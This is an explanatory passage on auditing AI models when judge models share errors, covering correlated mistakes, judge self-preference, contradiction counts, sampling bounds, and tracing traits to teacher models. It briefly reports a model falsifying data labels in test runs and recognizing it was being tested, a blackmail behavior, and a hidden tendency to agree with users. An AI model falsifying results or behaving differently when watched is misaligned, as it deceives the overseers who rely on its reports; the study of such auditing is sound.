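Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The first set had 12,032 questions answered by 349 models, and the second had 14,042 answered by 71 models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first set and 60% in the second, compared with 12.7% and 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. In a third test, 20 models rated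 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description, and their deviations from human ratings were also correlated across models.

Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Random choice is a weak baseline for this comparison because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Mistakes in the answer key could also make accurate models appear wrong together. Both may explain part of the agreement, but an auditor particularly needs a judge that can catch tempting wrong answers.

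Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers to grade the others. Each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, particularly those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong. A judge based on the old dosing assistant could therefore give a successor a lower score for asking about kidney function.

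Accurate models agree often simply because both are right. To separate this from shared error, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure called CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. For example, two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree about 65% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 90% of the time, κ is about 0.71. (The full measure uses the models' probabilities instead of single answers.)

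In Goel and colleagues' main experiment, nine judges graded 39 models' free-text answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. After controlling for accuracy, the researchers found correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although they scored 41% and 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Some of the remaining correlation may come from the difference between the two formats, but the pattern held for every judge. The researchers also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable, so a more capable judge is not necessarily more independent.

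A judge with a different design may not be independent either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) used 5,003 judgments that people had also made to compare three ordinary language models with two judges that write no text and return probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts. When one of these two judges, Jev, was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the other judge, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. That judge is itself a fine-tuned language model, so it differs from the three language models more in design than in origin. Some "errors" may reflect different rating conventions between humans and machines, since most of the judges were stricter than the human raters on most of the panels with graded scales.

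### Counting shared contradictions

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, November 2026) presents a way to prove that two models share some errors without knowing the right answers. The method gives each model two statements, exactly one of which is true. If both models accept both statements, they have both accepted the false one and so made the same error.

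Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false statement in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10, both models also accept the true one. The method counts these 6 contradictions, which show that the shared error rate is at least 6%. In the other 4 pairs, both models accept the false statement and reject the true one. Those answers are consistent, so the method can't distinguish them from correct answers.

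A dosing test could pair "this drug needs a lower dose when the kidneys are failing" with its negation. If both models confidently accept the wrong statement and reject the right one, the test misses the error. It also misses errors about kidneys if nobody thinks to write that pair, which is a serious limit for faults of omission. The guarantee no longer holds if a pair is badly written and both statements are true.

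Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on five data sets, four of which were suitable for contradiction counts. After they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions accounted for 30% to 78% of shared errors in the models' direct answers, depending on the data set. On three of the sets, 8% to 37% of what two models both accepted was false, but contradictions alone could prove only 2% to 11% false. The count is therefore a useful minimum, but a low count doesn't show that two models are independent.

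The paper also tests the common advice to choose a judge from another model family. If two models wrongly accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate at which both accept the same false statement is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √[p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose the first model has an error rate of 10%. A second model with the same error rate and ρ = 0.36 gives a shared error rate of 4.2%. A less similar model with ρ = 0.26 but an error rate of 15% gives 4.3%, so its lower accuracy cancels the benefit of its weaker correlation with the first model.

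Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read models' judgments from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false statements fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, shared acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A judge's origin is therefore worth considering, but its accuracy on the fault in question matters at least as much.

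### An audit in order

These results suggest an order for an audit. The order itself is an inference, and the steps have different amounts of evidence behind them.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. List situations the earlier policy rarely met | Inference from the gaps that logs and demonstrations leave |
| 2. Test against an outside standard | Tested in practice; outside tests have found faults that comparisons can miss |
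| 3. Use judges of different origin and human experts | Partly tested; changing the model family helps little, while expert corrections worked in simple games |
| 4. Sample many outputs | Tested with errors that researchers planted |
| 5. Vary the reference and β | Inference from the odds rule |
| 6. Trace the sources of the training data | Tested on a few known traits |

The list of rare situations has to come from outside the log. An auditor can compare how often a condition occurs among patients with how often the assistant's conversations mention it. If a condition affects 14% of patients but is mentioned in 1% of conversations, the log probably contains many patients whose condition the assistant never learned about. The list should also include situations that only the successor will reach, such as asking for a kidney test result and receiving a poor one.

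An outside standard can be a treatment guideline, a patient's later test results or any other outcome that doesn't depend on the old model. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, used real outcomes to check forecasts that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro made on 568 yes-or-no questions. On average, all three overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points. Comparing the models only with each other would not have revealed that they erred in the same direction.

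Spiro emphasizes that the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, but the overestimate the models shared is the more useful finding. The correlation is weaker evidence of a shared flaw than it appears, because each error is the forecast minus the same outcome, which makes errors correlate even if the forecasts are unrelated. Two forecasters who guess independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, would have errors that correlate at about 0.86 on questions that are equally likely to resolve either way.

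Experts help most when they have facts that the model and its automated judges lack, as with the doctor who corrects draft replies with the chart open. They should review a random sample of the answers that the judge passed, as well as those it flagged. In the earlier example, the judge passed 984 answers, of which 34 were faulty. A random sample of 100 passed answers has about a 97% chance of including at least one faulty answer. If the experts see only the 16 flagged answers, they will find none of those 34. Kim and colleagues also recommend calibrating each model-judge pair against known answers.

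A developer with little expert time can try sending experts the most doubtful cases first. Gorbett and colleagues trained a classifier to find shared errors among claims that two models accepted. On familiar data sets, 31% to 48% of the claims it ranked in the top tenth were shared errors, compared with 5% to 18% of randomly selected claims. It did much worse on unfamiliar data sets, so it should supplement the random sample, not replace it.

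### How many clean samples are enough

The audit should sample answers the way users will receive them, since *ErrOPD* showed that always taking the likeliest token can hide an error completely. The number of samples then limits what a clean result can establish. With zero failures in n independent tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

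(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Even with a perfect judge, the failure rate could be as high as 1% after 300 tests with no flags. If the judge detects only a share s of the failures, the upper bound after n such tests rises from 3/n to 3/(s · n). The judge that found 16 of 50 faults has s = 0.32, so 300 tests with no flags would leave a bound of about 3.1%. If the judge can't recognize the fault at all, no number of tests gives a bound.

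The tests also have to be independent. If a fault appears in every answer to 1% of prompts, sampling 300 answers to one prompt has only a 1% chance of finding it, while sampling one answer to each of 300 prompts has a 95% chance. An audit still needs repeated samples of the same prompt to find faults that appear only occasionally in answers to a prompt already on the list.

An upper bound on how often a model misbehaves applies only to the situations tested. In OpenAI's card for Astra, the testing organization Apollo Research reports that the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs (0.17%) of a simulated research task. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, the model did so in none of 20,000 runs, which puts the upper bound at 0.015%. Someone who had tested only with that explanation would have set a bound more than ten times too low for ordinary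 runs. Apollo also found frequent signs that Astra recognized it was being tested, and concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about its alignment.

### Separating the reference's faults from the reward's

Comparing the model with its reference is useful once an outside standard has exposed a fault. If the fault is equally common in both, the reward may have failed to change an inherited behavior. If it is more common in the new model, the reward may have made it worse. Training again with a different β can help test these explanations.

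The next table uses the odds rule to show how often three versions of the dosing assistant would ask about kidney function.

| Reference and reward | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference asks 2% of the time; reward is neutral | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Reference asks 2% of the time; asking scores 0.2 higher | 53% | 13% | 5% |
| Reference asks 20% of the time; asking scores 0.2 lower | 0.5% | 3% | 8% |

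At β = 0.1, the first and third assistants both rarely ask, and at almost the same rate. Raising β doesn't change the first but improves the third, because the third's failure to ask comes mainly from its reward. Fixing the first requires a reward that favors asking or a reference that asks more often. The third already has a better reference, so the fix is to correct its reward.

The developer can also check by replacing the reference. If the new reference asks 20% of the time and the reward is neutral, the first assistant's rate should also move to 20%. The developer should also start training from the new reference, because a short run can preserve old habits regardless of the penalty.

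This diagnostic is inferred from the formula and has not been tested as an audit procedure. Real training may stop before it reaches the optimum, and common implementations only approximate the penalty in the formula. The extra runs also take a lot of compute. A developer could use a smaller model, but would have to check that it has the same fault.

### Tracing an answer to a teacher

When a model has learned from several others, the developer also needs to know where each habit came from. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, trace sentences written by a distilled model. They compare the probabilities that the teacher, the student before distillation, and the distilled model assign to each sentence when given the same text. A sentence's score is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so long sentences don't automatically get lower scores.

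Suppose a sentence scores 0.6 under the teacher, 0.1 under the original student and 0.7 under the distilled model. The method attributes this sentence to the teacher. It attributes a sentence to the student if the original student's score is much higher than the teacher's. If those two scores are close, the method labels the sentence "shared" when the distilled model's score is also close to them, and generally "boosted" when distillation has changed the score.

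Liu and colleagues applied this to three distilled models on hard math and science questions. On average, over 70% of the sentences at each position came from the teacher or were boosted. So students reproduce a teacher's habits on new questions, and distillation can also strengthen habits the student already had. In the smaller models, boosted sentences were more common in wrong answers than in right ones.

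The method needs access to all three models, which a developer who bought a teacher's outputs may not have. It also compares probabilities without establishing cause. If the teacher, the original student and the distilled model all give the standard dose immediately, the method labels that answer "shared" whether or not it is safe.

Ordinary records are therefore at least as important. For every training example, the developer should record the name and version of the model that wrote it, the instructions that model received, the reward used to train that model and the filters the example passed. OpenAI's search for the origin of the goblins depended on separating outputs by personality and reward. Records also let the developer replace one teacher's answers with another's, train again and see whether the fault becomes rarer, as Conmy did with blackmail. This experiment gives stronger evidence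 of cause than comparing probabilities.

Models from different companies may share an origin. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. A developer who finds a match this close should ask both suppliers about their training data before counting the models as two independent judges.

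### Auditing for hidden traits

Records matter most for traits that don't show in the training data. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, studied whether an audit before training can predict that a student will pick up such a trait. In a small network built for the purpose, one check's scores had a rank correlation of about 0.95 with the amount of the trait that transferred.

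The result did not carry over to language models. None of the checks that Madl tried before training was reliable when traits passed between those models in naturally occurring ways. Some traits could be found and reduced after training, but all four audits missed others, including a tendency to agree with users, in two model families. Madl warns that a check can give false assurance when a developer uses it outside the setting where it works, and says the main control for the hardest cases should be in the training pipeline.

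A developer can at least find out what an audit can detect. One way is to give a test teacher a harmless trait, train a student on its outputs, measure the student directly to confirm it acquired the trait, and then run the audit without telling the auditors what to look for. This proposal is an inference from how researchers use planted errors, and finding one planted trait doesn't show that the audit would find another. But if the audit misses a trait the student is known to have, a clean result on the real model should not count in favor of release. The developer should then judge the model by what is known about its teachers, and replace any teacher whose history nobody can establish.
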